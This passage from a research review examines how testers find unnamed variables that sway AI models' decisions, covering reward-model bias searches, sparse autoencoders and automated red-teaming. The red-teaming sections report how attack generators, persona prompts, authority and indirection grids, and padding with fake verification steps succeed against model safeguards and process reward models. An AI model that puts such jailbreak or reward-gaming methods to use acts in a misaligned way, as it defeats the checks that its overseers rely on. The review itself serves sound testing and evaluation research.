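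The researchers also ran the whole loan test five times on Gemma 3 12B with different random seeds. The program found an effect of gender in all five runs, of English proficiency and formality in four each, and of minority ethnicity in two. No effect changed direction between runs. A single run can miss a variable that another would find, so testers should run the program several times if possible.

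### A variable that the model never proposes

The program's most important limitation is that it can't test a variable unless someone or something proposes it. The researchers accept this and say it applies to any automated way of generating hypotheses.

The sample of 30 applications makes this worse. If 1% of applications have some unusual property, a random sample of 30 has only a 26% chance of including one. Clustering might improve the odds, but only if the property affects how the program groups the texts. Even if o3 receives such an application, it has to identify the property as one that could matter. It isn't given any decisions, so it can't detect, for example, that the target model rejects most applications with a particular layout. And because the prompt is about human bias, o3 may overlook properties that would affect a language model but not a person.

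More proposals would help a little, and they are cheap. Proposing variables cost $1.19 of the study's roughly $5,043 in model fees, most of which went on running the target models. Testing more variables requires a stricter Bonferroni threshold, but this makes the test only slightly less sensitive. With 1,600 pairs, halving the threshold from 0.001 to 0.0005 raises the smallest effect that the test can detect 80% of the time from 4.6 to 4.8 points. A tester could ask several models, use different prompts and show them far more than 30 inputs, as long as there is money to test the results.

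People can also propose variables. The program accepts a handwritten list, which is how the researchers tested Spanish ability and formality in other tasks. A loan officer may know about writing habits that o3 wouldn't consider. Human researchers are still finding new biases in reward models, which score other models' responses. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five reward models and found previously unknown preferences for the styles of particular language models and for certain orders of answers. But people and language models may overlook the same things, since the models learned largely from human writing.

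### Refining a proposal after testing it

*Biases in the Blind Spot* also suggests using test results to improve the proposals. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) did this for Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. They gave a language model a set of responses with their scores and asked what the high-scoring ones had in common. Other models then rewrote responses to add or remove each proposed property. A property counted as a bias if the reward model preferred it on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for a human judge, did not. The program kept the most promising proposals, generated variations on them and tested again.

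One line of proposals led to a surprising result:

| Round | Proposed property | Average change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 |

The first two proposals were wrong, because the reward model gave lower scores to responses with either property. The program kept them because it was looking for the best trade-offs between the two models' preferences, and Claude's preference against them was very strong. By the third attempt, the program had found a real bias that few people would have thought to test. But the search started with a typing error in one of the sampled responses, and without it the program might never have tried spacing.

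The search produced 17 candidate biases in seven of the 20 topics, and 10 of them were significant for both models on new data. Wang and colleagues think they are unlikely to have missed any obvious and widespread bias, but say they probably did not find every bias.

They also planted three biases to see when the language model would propose the right property. It often succeeded even when the planted bias was weak compared with random variation in the scores. It did worse when nearly all or nearly none of the responses had the property. The bank's test with only formal applications had the same problem.

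It isn't clear how much the repeated refinement helped. Wang and colleagues compared five rounds of refinement with three rounds and with a single large batch, keeping the number of proposals the same. Five rounds did best, but the researchers ran each version only once. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found that independent attempts often match this kind of evolutionary search with far less model-generated text. Its tasks came from mathematics and system optimization, so the result may not apply to finding biases, but it suggests comparing the methods using equal amounts of generated text rather than equal numbers of proposals.

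When responses are very short, a tester can try every possible response instead of relying on proposals. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) scored every token in the vocabulary (a token is a word or part of a word) as a possible response to a question. This includes tokens that nobody would have thought to test, but there are too many possible responses of even a few sentences to score them all.

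### Learning from a model's mistakes

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) looked for biases in language models that judge which of two answers is better. Its program starts with seven known biases, such as a preference for longer answers. A second language model, the teacher, rewrites wrong answers to appeal to one of these biases. When the judge picks a wrong answer, it has to explain its choice and then elaborate on that explanation. The teacher uses these explanations to propose new biases, which the program tests and adds to the list for the next round.

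The program reported between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven judges. This is probably too many, because the program accepted any proposal that raised the judge's error rate on the test set, however slightly. An edit with no real effect could pass almost half the time by chance. Unlike *Biases in the Blind Spot*, the study did not test for significance or correct for the number of proposals.

Length is another possible explanation. The rewritten answers were longer than the originals, so Lai and colleagues cut them to about the original length and tested two judges again:

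| Judge | Error rate, original answers | Rewritten answers | Rewritten and shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9% | 46.4% | 27.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.7% | 54.7% | 36.1% |

Shortening the answers removed about 86% of the increase in error rate for Llama and 93% for Mistral. Lai and colleagues conclude that length isn't the whole explanation, since error rates stayed above their original levels. The result doesn't prove that length caused most of the errors either, because cutting off the end of an answer may also remove the text that was meant to trigger the bias. Still, it leaves little firm evidence for the dozens of separate biases.

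*RewardExplainer* (2026), a smaller study of reward models, asked for explanations of the scores on 50 pairs of responses and removed explanations that failed a test with edited responses. Six candidate biases remained, including preferences for redundant detail and prestigious-sounding language. Training three reward models on data designed to counter these biases improved their results on two tests of bias, which suggests that at least some of the explanations were right.

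A tester can also ask the target model which edits would change its decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often suggest edits that change their decisions. Asking a model to base its edits on a stated rationale made the edits look more like those a person would choose, but less likely to change the decision. The suggestions are useful as candidates if the tester tries each one and checks whether the decision changes.

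### Starting from a strange response

A program can start with a surprising output and look for its cause, instead of asking what might matter in an input. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collected 30 responses to each. Another model, typically Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and picked out unexpected behavior. It then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collected new responses and measured how often the behavior still occurred.

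In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function that took two numbers called "max" and "min". For the inputs 10 and 2, the function returned a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the numbers were renamed "a" and "b", it made this error in only one of 30. Other names suggesting a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the error. In another case, a model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because of the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". Changing "I'm hooked on" to "I love" kept it a comedy.

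Testers would be unlikely to list either variable in advance. Each investigation costs only about $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the resulting explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, and they rely instead on the measured effects of the edits. In their evaluation, they count an edit as changing the behavior only if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points.

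This approach is much less suited to the bank's problem. A rejected loan application doesn't look strange by itself, especially when the model gives a plausible reason. An effect of three or four points appears only when a tester compares hundreds of applications, and the tester must already know which property to compare.

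## Can unsupervised analysis of text and activations reveal unnamed variables?

A program can compare a model's decisions across thousands of properties before anyone has named them. It groups similar inputs without human labels and looks for groups where the target model behaves differently. A person or a language model then identifies what each group has in common, and the tester checks whether that property changes the model's behavior. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, o3 proposed variables from 30 loan applications without access to the decisions, whereas the methods below can use every application and decision.

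### Slice discovery

A set of inputs can contain subgroups that nobody labeled, and a model may do much worse on some of them than its average score suggests. Researchers call this hidden stratification, and the search for such subgroups slice discovery or slice finding. Early slice-finding programs searched through recorded details, such as which branch received an application, so they only worked if someone had recorded the right detail.

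George (Sohoni et al., 2020) and Domino (Eyuboglu et al., 2022) group inputs by their embeddings instead. They also use the model's predictions and the correct answers to find groups of similar inputs on which the model does badly. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) note that this work has mostly dealt with image classifiers and a few simple language tasks. For the bank, such a method might cluster many wrongly rejected applications together, and a tester who read them might notice that most are casual.

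Clusters are hard to interpret. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) found that different people formed different hypotheses from the same slice of images. Even when a description matched most of the images in a slice, the model didn't necessarily do badly on all images of that kind. Suppose a program collects 20 wrongly rejected applications and 18 of them are casual. The program chose them because the screener got them wrong, so they don't show how the screener treats casual applications in general. To find that out, the tester has to collect new casual applications and measure the screener's error rate on them.

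### How a sparse autoencoder works

Ordinary clustering puts each application in one group, but an application can be casual, short and about a vacation at once. A sparse autoencoder describes each text with several units, which *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* compares to tags.

It takes an embedding *e*, turns it into a long list of unit activations *z*, and then tries to rebuild the embedding from that list:

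*z* = ReLU(TopK(*W*ₑ(*e* − *b*₀) + *b*ₑ))

*ê* = *W*ₔ*z* + *b*ₔ

The first line, the encoder, gives every unit a score using a table of learned numbers, *W*ₑ, and two learned offsets, *b*₀ and *b*ₑ. TopK keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. If *k* is 2 and six units score 0.9, 0.1, −0.3, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, only the first and fourth stay active. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds the embedding by adding up one learned direction for each active unit.

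Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the loss, ‖*e* − *ê*‖², the squared distance between the real embedding and the rebuilt one. An older version has no TopK step and instead adds a penalty, λ‖*z*‖₁, that grows with the total activation. Both versions push the network to describe each text with few units, and in practice many units each come to respond to one recognizable property. However, the loss doesn't require units to correspond to recognizable properties, and it doesn't include the target model's decisions.

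Researchers used sparse autoencoders in this way on language models' activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text, before they used them on text embeddings. Analyzing the target model's activations could reveal distinctions that the model itself makes, but the tester needs access to the inside of the model.

### From loan decisions to named variables

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) describes HypotheSAEs, a method for finding properties of texts that predict an outcome. For example, it could be used to look for properties of loan applications that predict a screener's decision.

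First, the program computes an embedding of every application and trains a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings. More units allow finer distinctions. For restaurant reviews, an autoencoder with 16 units might have one for prices, while one with 32 might have separate units for high and low prices. The researchers used 1,024 units for restaurant reviews, with at most 32 active per review.

Second, the program selects units that predict the outcome. It fits a regression with a penalty on the coefficients, known as the lasso:

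minimize (1/*N*)‖*y* − *Zβ*‖² + λ‖*β*‖₁

Here *y* lists the outcomes of *N* texts, *Z* holds the activations of every unit on every text, and *β* holds one coefficient per unit. For yes-or-no outcomes, the program uses the logistic version. The penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and the program adjusts λ until the desired number, usually 20, remain nonzero.

Third, a language model names each selected unit. GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate the unit strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and describes what distinguishes the two groups. It does this three times. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, then applies each description to 200 other texts, and the program keeps the description that best matches the unit's activity.

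Finally, GPT-4o-mini marks which texts in a held-out set fit each description, and a new regression uses these marks instead of the units to test whether the descriptions predict the outcome. With 20 descriptions, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05 / 20, or 0.0025.

The naming step matters because a unit can predict decisions well while its name doesn't. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much the name can lose. Call the difference in average outcome between texts with and without a property its gap. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the name's gap and the unit's gap differ by at most

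(1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(name doesn't apply), P(unit inactive))

Precision is how often the unit is active when the name applies, and recall is how often the name applies when the unit is active. Suppose a unit is active in 20% of applications, those applications have an approval rate 20 points lower than the rest, and the unit's name has 90% precision and recall. The approval gap for the named property can differ from the unit's gap by at most 0.1 / 0.8, or 12.5 points, so it must be at least 7.5 points. Better names also helped in practice. For the same 20 units on restaurant reviews, the best of ten candidate names explained 76% of the variation in ratings and the worst explained 61%.

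### How well did HypotheSAEs do?

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods on three tasks: predicting which of two headlines got more clicks, how many stars a restaurant review gave, and which party a speaker in the US Congress belonged to. BERTopic clusters embeddings into topics. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model name its units. HypoGeniC shows a language model labeled examples and asks for hypotheses. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per task, and the table shows how many were significant on held-out data.

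| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

HypotheSAEs was also cheap, costing $1.29 on the speeches. BERTopic cost less, at $0.19, but HypoGeniC cost $11.02 and NLParam cost $69.92, even though those two used only 20,000 of the 114,000 training texts.

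The count favors methods that produce varied hypotheses, because each hypothesis has to add information beyond the other 19 in the same regression. Rewarding variety is reasonable when the aim is to find variables nobody has listed. The advantage was smaller on total predictive power, and HypoGeniC did slightly better on reviews, explaining 78% of the variation against 76%. But some of HypoGeniC's hypotheses, such as disappointment with the overall dining experience, nearly restate the rating.

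The headlines offer the best evidence that HypotheSAEs can find new variables, because other researchers had already studied them closely. Five hypotheses from an earlier study, which also used a language model, predicted the more popular headline with an AUC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the 15 from HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant alongside the earlier five. One of the 15 was that headlines addressing collective human responsibility got fewer clicks.

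*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) points out that the second step accepts any statistical model, so a tester can select units while accounting for variables they already know. For example, the bank's tester could look for units that predict rejection among people with high debt, where formality has its 35-point effect, instead of averaging over everyone.

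### Finding where two models differ

BehaviorBox uses a similar approach to compare two language models. Tjuatja and Neubig represent each word in a large collection of text by 770 numbers, of which 768 come from an embedding of the word in its context and two are the probabilities that the models gave to that word. They train a sparse autoencoder with 3,000 units on these lists. Because the two probabilities could otherwise have little effect on what the autoencoder learns, they scale them up to make 70% of the input's total magnitude.

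For each unit, the program collects the words that activate it most, up to 50. It keeps the unit only if the models' probabilities for these words typically differ by more than 0.1, or by a factor of more than about 2.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then names the group of words and checks the name in a second round, and the researchers correct or discard names that don't fit.

One study compared versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2, two families of open models, on about 80 million words. Larger models were better at predicting archaic spelling and dialect. The chat version of Llama 2 7B was much worse than the base version at predicting text overall but did better on 17 of the 26 features that distinguished them, many involving storytelling and common phrases. Llama and OLMo models of the same size had almost identical overall scores, but these pairs had the most distinguishing features, including tabs,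 quotation marks and commas.

Tjuatja and Neubig didn't compare BehaviorBox with other discovery methods, and they judged most of its findings by inspection. In their one independent check, they had Llama 13B and OLMo 13B write freely, took 500 texts from each, and counted eight strings that BehaviorBox had associated with one model or the other. Six differed in the predicted direction at the 5% level. With a Bonferroni correction for eight tests, only tabs, "https" and commas would pass.

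*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to the responses of newer models. It found that Grok 4 asked users for more context more often than GPT-5 did, by 45.6 points, and that GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, produced garbled characters more often than a Qwen model, which few testers would have thought to check. These are properties of outputs, so a tester would still have to find out which inputs cause them.

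### The dispute over discovery

Sparse autoencoders have done poorly in several large evaluations. On 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used a sparse autoencoder's units did no better than those that used the language model's activations directly. Prompting a model to talk about a chosen concept also worked better than adjusting one of the autoencoder's units. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

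Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that these failures have little bearing on discovery. In all of these tasks, the researcher names a concept and then tries to detect or change it, whereas in discovery the concept is the result. They cite an analysis of human preference data that found people often favored toxic responses, and another that found a model preparing the rhyme for a poem's second line before writing that line. Several of them also developed HypotheSAEs, so they aren't neutral. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) takes the same view of most criticisms, but cites Peng and colleagues for it.

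Their main argument is that a tester can catch an unreliable unit later. Once the unit has a name, a language model can mark every text for the named property, and the tester can discard the unit. For example, the loan screener approves 70% of formal applications and 50% of casual ones, in equal numbers. If a unit is active on only a roughly random half of the casual applications, approval is 50% where it is active and about 63% elsewhere. That 13-point gap is probably enough for the program to select the unit. If the language model then names it "casual writing" and marks all the applications for that property, the full 20-point gap appears.

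Units do miss texts in this way. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts resembling those that activated a unit, then checked whether the new texts also activated it. Of 1,347 units with clear interpretations, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts and 23 to at most a fifth. Human judges rated 79% of a sample of the missed texts indistinguishable from the originals, so most of the misses seem to come from the units rather than from flaws in the new texts. Most units responded to most of the new texts, but the study left out the rarest units.

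Rare properties are a particular worry because testers are probably less likely to have thought of them. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and measured how often a unit stayed active. For rare units in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the rate fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as the number of units allowed to be active rose from 32 to 128. Many rare units were barely strong enough to be among those allowed to be active, so a slight change of wording could deactivate them. Common units were much more stable. Changing the training method raised the rate for rare units by 8.83 points, which only partly fixed the problem.

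Re-marking the texts doesn't help if the autoencoder never learned a unit for the variable. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 units, only 30% of the units in one autoencoder had a close match in the other. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, the figure was 42%, and about 35% of units appeared in only one of nine training runs. Some of these had clear interpretations, so a tester who trains a single autoencoder could miss a useful variable. Training several and pooling their candidates should help, though the tester would then have to correct for more tests.

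In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer a more optimistic explanation. They argue that text embeddings combine a fixed set of basic features, and that larger autoencoders recover more of them, starting with the most common. About 70% of the units in a 4,096-unit autoencoder had a match in every larger one tested, up to 131,072 units. Between autoencoders trained on different data, 26 to 59% of units matched. These results are consistent with Paulo and Belrose, who also found that the units shared by every run tended to be among the most active. Both sets of results suggest that a tester can find common properties more reliably than rare ones.

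The 2026 comparison with random baselines raises a different doubt. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built autoencoders whose units were partly random. In one version, each unit's direction started at random and training could move it only slightly. These baselines nearly matched fully trained autoencoders:

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
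|---|---|---|
| Another model can predict a unit's activity from its description | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Individual units identify known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing units changes one fact and leaves others alone | 0.73 | 0.72 |

With tens of thousands of units, some will match almost any concept by chance, so being able to name a unit clearly is weak evidence that training has found a distinction the model uses.

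Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, which applies a TopK rule to each input as HypotheSAEs does, recovered 43%. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a verdict on the method.

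The held-out test partly protects discovery from chance matches, because a chance match in the training texts is unlikely to predict decisions on new ones. But Korznikov and colleagues didn't test hypothesis generation. Running HypotheSAEs with partly random units, and counting how many hypotheses remained significant, would show how much the units' training contributes.

### A unit that predicts decisions but doesn't affect them

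Even a perfectly reliable unit may only be correlated with the cause. Suppose a unit is active when an application ends with "Sent from my phone". This line appears in 90% of casual applications and 10% of formal ones, and the screener ignores it. In 1,000 applications, half of them casual, the results would be:

| Comparison | Approved with the line | Approved without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
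| All applications as written | 52% | 68% | −16 points |
| Casual applications only | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Formal applications only | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Every application in both versions | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The unit easily passes the held-out test, since a 16-point difference in 1,000 applications would almost never arise by chance. It fails the counterfactual test in the last row, where the tester changes each application only by adding or removing the line. If the autoencoder also had a unit for casual writing, the regression would probably select that one, but a single training run might not produce such a unit.

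The headline results have the same limitation. The website Upworthy randomly chose which headline each reader saw, so differences in clicks between two headlines do show an effect of the headline. But the two could differ in tone, length and subject, and nobody varied these properties separately. A failed candidate can still be useful, because the tester could read the applications with the phone line, ask what else they have in common, and so discover formality.

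Like the earlier methods, this one can't separate two properties that always occur together, or find casual writing if every application is formal. Rare properties are nearly as difficult. If 1% of 2,500 applications are in all capitals and the tester holds out a fifth of the 2,500 for the final check, that check will include only about five applications in capitals. The embedding can also lose information. If it is the same for single and triple spaces, no unit can represent the difference, so the method would miss the spacing bias that Wang and colleagues found in a reward model. To find these variables, the tester needs different inputs or a different way of representing the text.

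## Which variables does automated red-teaming explore, and which does it leave fixed?

Slice discovery and sparse autoencoders can only find properties that already occur in the tester's inputs, whereas automated red-teaming generates new inputs. A program, usually another language model, searches for inputs that make the target model behave badly. Most people use it to look for weaknesses in a model's safeguards, but each failure is also a clue to a relevant feature. The design of the search determines which features it can find.

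### Red-teaming as a search

In the search, a generator writes inputs, the target model responds, a judge scores the responses, and a rule determines which inputs to build on next.

Suppose each loan application consists of a short letter and a form with the applicant's figures. The bank's tester keeps the form fixed and uses the generator to rewrite the letter. The judge measures how much each letter lowers the approval rate compared with a plain letter containing the same facts. The rule selects the letters with the largest drops, and the generator produces variations on them.

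This search could find casual writing by chance, even if every application in the bank's archive is formal and nobody has listed formality as a variable. But it can't find anything that depends on the form, on a second message from the applicant, or on a kind of letter that the generator never produces.

### Rewarding success alone

If the search is judged only by how much the score drops, it tends to keep finding the same problem. Once it finds that slang lowers an applicant's score by 35 points, it is unlikely to explore an odd ordering of facts that lowers the score by eight. The tester ends up with hundreds of letters that all show the effect of the same variable.

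Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this narrowing. The generator was Qwen2.5-14B, and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model that was also in training to refuse the attacks that had worked. For each harmful request in the training set, the generator wrote 16 attacks. Each attack earned a reward *r* of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, and training then strengthened or weakened the generator's tendency to write it in proportion to

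*A* = (*r* − *r̄*) / σ

where *r̄* and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If four attacks succeed, each of them gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. A success that closely copies the other three gets as much as one that is completely different.

Tava measured variety by the average distance between the embeddings of attacks written for the same request, as a percentage of its value before training. These are the results after 24 updates to the generator, with success measured against the original, untrained target:

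| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety remaining | 63% | 61% | 63% |
| Variety remaining, attacks of similar length | 71% | 68% | 72% |
| First attempts that succeed, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First attempts that succeed, after training | 85% | 58% | 77% |

The second row is there because the attacks grew longer during training, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Length seems to explain some of the loss of variety but not most of it.

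Tava also sorted the successful attacks into seven broad strategies. One accounted for 14% of successes early in training and 63% late in training. Its share also differed between runs. It was 79% at the end of the first run and 32% at the end of the third, so pooling several runs helps here too. Two other strategies together made up about 0.1% of the late successes, so a tester who read only late successes would probably miss them.

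The experiment had no comparison group rewarded for variety, so it doesn't prove that the success-only reward caused the narrowing. Tava also saw interim results before deciding when to stop, which may make the figures look more certain than they are.

### Keeping the strongest example in each cell

Quality-diversity search changes the rule so that an input can survive by being different. It sorts inputs by descriptors, properties that the tester chooses in advance. In MAP-Elites, a widely used version, the steps are:

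1. Divide each descriptor into levels, which together form a grid.
2. Place some starting inputs in their cells.
3. Pick an input from the grid and change it.
4. Score the new input and work out which cell it belongs in.
5. Keep it if that cell is empty or if it beats the input already there.
6. Go back to step 3.

Suppose the bank's tester chooses two descriptors, the length of the letter and the fact that comes first. Each cell below shows the largest drop in approval so far, in percentage points:

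| | Income first | Debt first | Purpose first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 9 | 31 |
| Long | 2 | empty | 6 |

A new long letter that puts debt first and lowers approval by 5 points is added because its cell is empty. A new short letter that puts the purpose first is rejected, even though it lowers approval by 28 points, because the letter already in its cell lowers it by 31. A search for the largest drops would rank the second letter above the first.

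The 31-point letter may be full of slang. Formality isn't a descriptor, so the letter goes in the "short, purpose first" cell either way, and the tester could easily attribute its score to its length or order instead. Because each cell holds only one letter, the search has no reason to keep both a formal and a casual letter of the same length and order. The winners' scores are also subject to regression to the mean, so the tester should rerun the winning letters before drawing conclusions.

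### Who chooses the descriptors?

Rainbow Teaming brought this kind of search to language models in 2024. According to *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), Rainbow Teaming and a successor, RainbowPlus, varied the risk category and attack style, but not who was supposedly asking. Deng and colleagues added that variable by having the generator write as a particular person.

With RainbowPlus alone, 11% of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded. Two personas of expert red-teamers raised this to 18% and 28%, and two of ordinary users raised it to 13%. All four made the wording less varied, lowering the variety score from 0.61 to between 0.49 and 0.60. When a model invented ordinary users to suit each prompt, the success rate was 15% and the variety score was 0.67, both higher than with RainbowPlus alone. GPT-4o was the generator, target and judge in all of these tests, so the results may not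 carry over to other combinations of models. Earlier searches had no descriptor for the person asking, and running them for longer would not have added one, so researchers had to think of it themselves.

A finer grid doesn't solve this problem. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) used a 25-by-25 grid whose two descriptors were how indirectly a prompt makes its request and how much authority the writer claims. After 15,000 queries per model, the search had filled 63% of the cells for Llama-3-8B, 36% for GPT-OSS-20B and 72% for GPT-5-Mini. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, responses scored above 0.5 in 370 cells for Llama, 146 for GPT-OSS and none for GPT-5-Mini.

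The GPT-5-Mini result is reassuring about those two variables in single text messages. The study didn't test longer conversations, and its grid had no descriptor for other variables, such as dialect or prompt length.

The grid search didn't always fill the most cells either. On GPT-OSS-20B, a method that simply refines prompts toward success filled 63% of the cells, but only 73 of the filled cells contained harmful responses, half as many as the grid search found.

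### What a full grid leaves out

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, August 2026) shows both the value and the limits of searching over a grid. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and its scores are used to train other models or choose between their answers. The search started with correct solutions to grade-school math problems and looked for edits that made the final answer wrong but raised the score. The grid covered five kinds of edit and five amounts of each.

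For one model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, padding a wrong solution with steps that pretend to check the work succeeded 44 times, with a largest gain of 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1. This happened when the overall score was the mean of the step scores. If *k* steps have a mean score of *r̄*, adding *m* steps with a mean of *ū* changes the overall score by

*m* / (*k* + *m*) × (*ū* − *r̄*)

Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and the overall score is their mean, 0.7. Padding them with four more steps that each score 0.95 raises the overall score to 0.825. If the overall score is instead the lowest step score, it stays at 0.1. Shihab and Afrin ran the search under both rules and found only one success with the lowest-score rule. The comparison showed that the rule for combining scores, which wasn't one of their descriptors, largely determined whether padding worked.

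Filling all 25 cells of the grid doesn't cover every kind of edit. Two edits in the same cell may differ greatly in meaning, and whole families of edits may lie outside the grid and remain untested.

Even inside the grid, the share of cells covered is a poor guide to the worst case. Shihab and Afrin built an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities and "repaired" every cell that the search had reached. With 82% of the cells repaired, the worst remaining cell had 95% of the original maximum severity, and with 96% repaired, it had 62%. They prove that the share of cells covered can't by itself give a useful limit on the worst case.

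With more information, a tester can put an upper limit on the worst-case severity. If every tested input has a severity of at most ε, every possible input lies within distance *r* of a tested one, and severity changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, then the limit is ε + *Lr*. But it is hard to see how a tester would establish *L* or *r* for ordinary text.

### Searching without a grid

Instead of using descriptors, a program can group similar prompts as it searches. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, did this with an evolutionary search, which creates new prompts by altering and combining earlier ones. The groups determine which prompts the program combines, so that one successful group doesn't replace the others. Shelar and Desell compared two measures of similarity, one based on embeddings and one on whether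 each prompt implies the other, and two ways of using them to form groups.

The highest-scoring prompts became less varied in every setup, and more groups didn't reliably mean more varied prompts. One combination produced a few large groups with mixed topics. Its grouping method links prompts in chains, so if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up together even if A and C have little in common.

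The tester therefore no longer has to name descriptors but still has to decide what counts as similar. If the embedding mostly reflects subject matter, the search may group a formal and a casual letter about the same vacation together and keep only one of them.

### Petri and Bloom

Petri and Bloom are open-source tools from Anthropic that test models in whole simulated conversations. In Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, the tester writes seed instructions in ordinary language, such as a paragraph about a user who may be having a manic episode. A model called the auditor turns the seed into a scenario, plays the user and simulates any tools. If an approach doesn't work on the model being tested, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another. A judge model then scores the transcript.

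Petri explores broadly. Its current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 built-in seeds and 38 dimensions for judging, so a conversation about one kind of misbehavior can reveal another. The auditor searches adaptively within each seed, but people supply the list of seeds and the auditor doesn't add to it.

Anthropic's researchers brainstorm seeds widely, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues, according to *Petri 2.0* (2026). They then try drafts on a few models and drop the drafts that seem uninformative. The models sometimes include older ones, which misbehave more readily. Filtering seeds this way is practical, but it could screen out scenarios that only affect newer models. Anthropic also warns that absolute scores depend on the number of seeds that could plausibly bring out a given behavior, and that this number is "largely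 arbitrary".

Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025) measures one behavior in depth. The tester describes the behavior and can add example transcripts. In four stages, the program analyzes the description, writes many scenarios, plays them out with the target model, and scores the transcripts. Gupta and colleagues suggest finding a behavior with Petri and then using Bloom to measure how common it is.

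Both tools are now part of Meridian Labs' software. Anthropic handed Petri to the nonprofit in May 2026, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Version 3, which came with the handover, lets users change the auditor and target separately and connects Petri to Bloom.

*Petri Bloom*, Meridian Labs' current version of Bloom, lets the tester specify some variables explicitly as "variations", such as emotional pressure or a user who claims to be a manager. For each variation, the program makes a slightly altered copy of every scenario. Five scenarios with two variations therefore give 15 tests, made up of the five originals and ten altered copies. Each copy has only one change, so the tests can't show whether emotional pressure and a claim to authority interact.

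When Gupta and colleagues ran the same scenarios five times each, those with middling average scores varied the most from run to run. Slightly altered versions of a scenario showed the same pattern. Repeated runs are therefore important, because a difference between one run of a scenario and one run of an altered version could easily be due to chance.

### The model that writes the scenarios

A seed specifies only a few properties, and the auditor or scenario writer fills in the rest. Nobody chooses those details as variables, but they can differ systematically from one auditor or scenario writer to another. In Priest's complaint study, which had a similar problem, the choice of rewriting model mattered far more than the writer's persona.

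Gupta and colleagues examined this by asking four models to write 100 scenarios each for a test of political bias. The models covered a similar spread of topics but differed in other ways:

| Scenario writer | Usual type of question | Political charge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Opinions | Baseline for comparison |
| Grok 4 | Opinions | Many more questions with a Democratic slant |
| GPT-5 | Policy | Almost all neutral |
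| Kimi K2 | Policy | More questions with a conservative slant |

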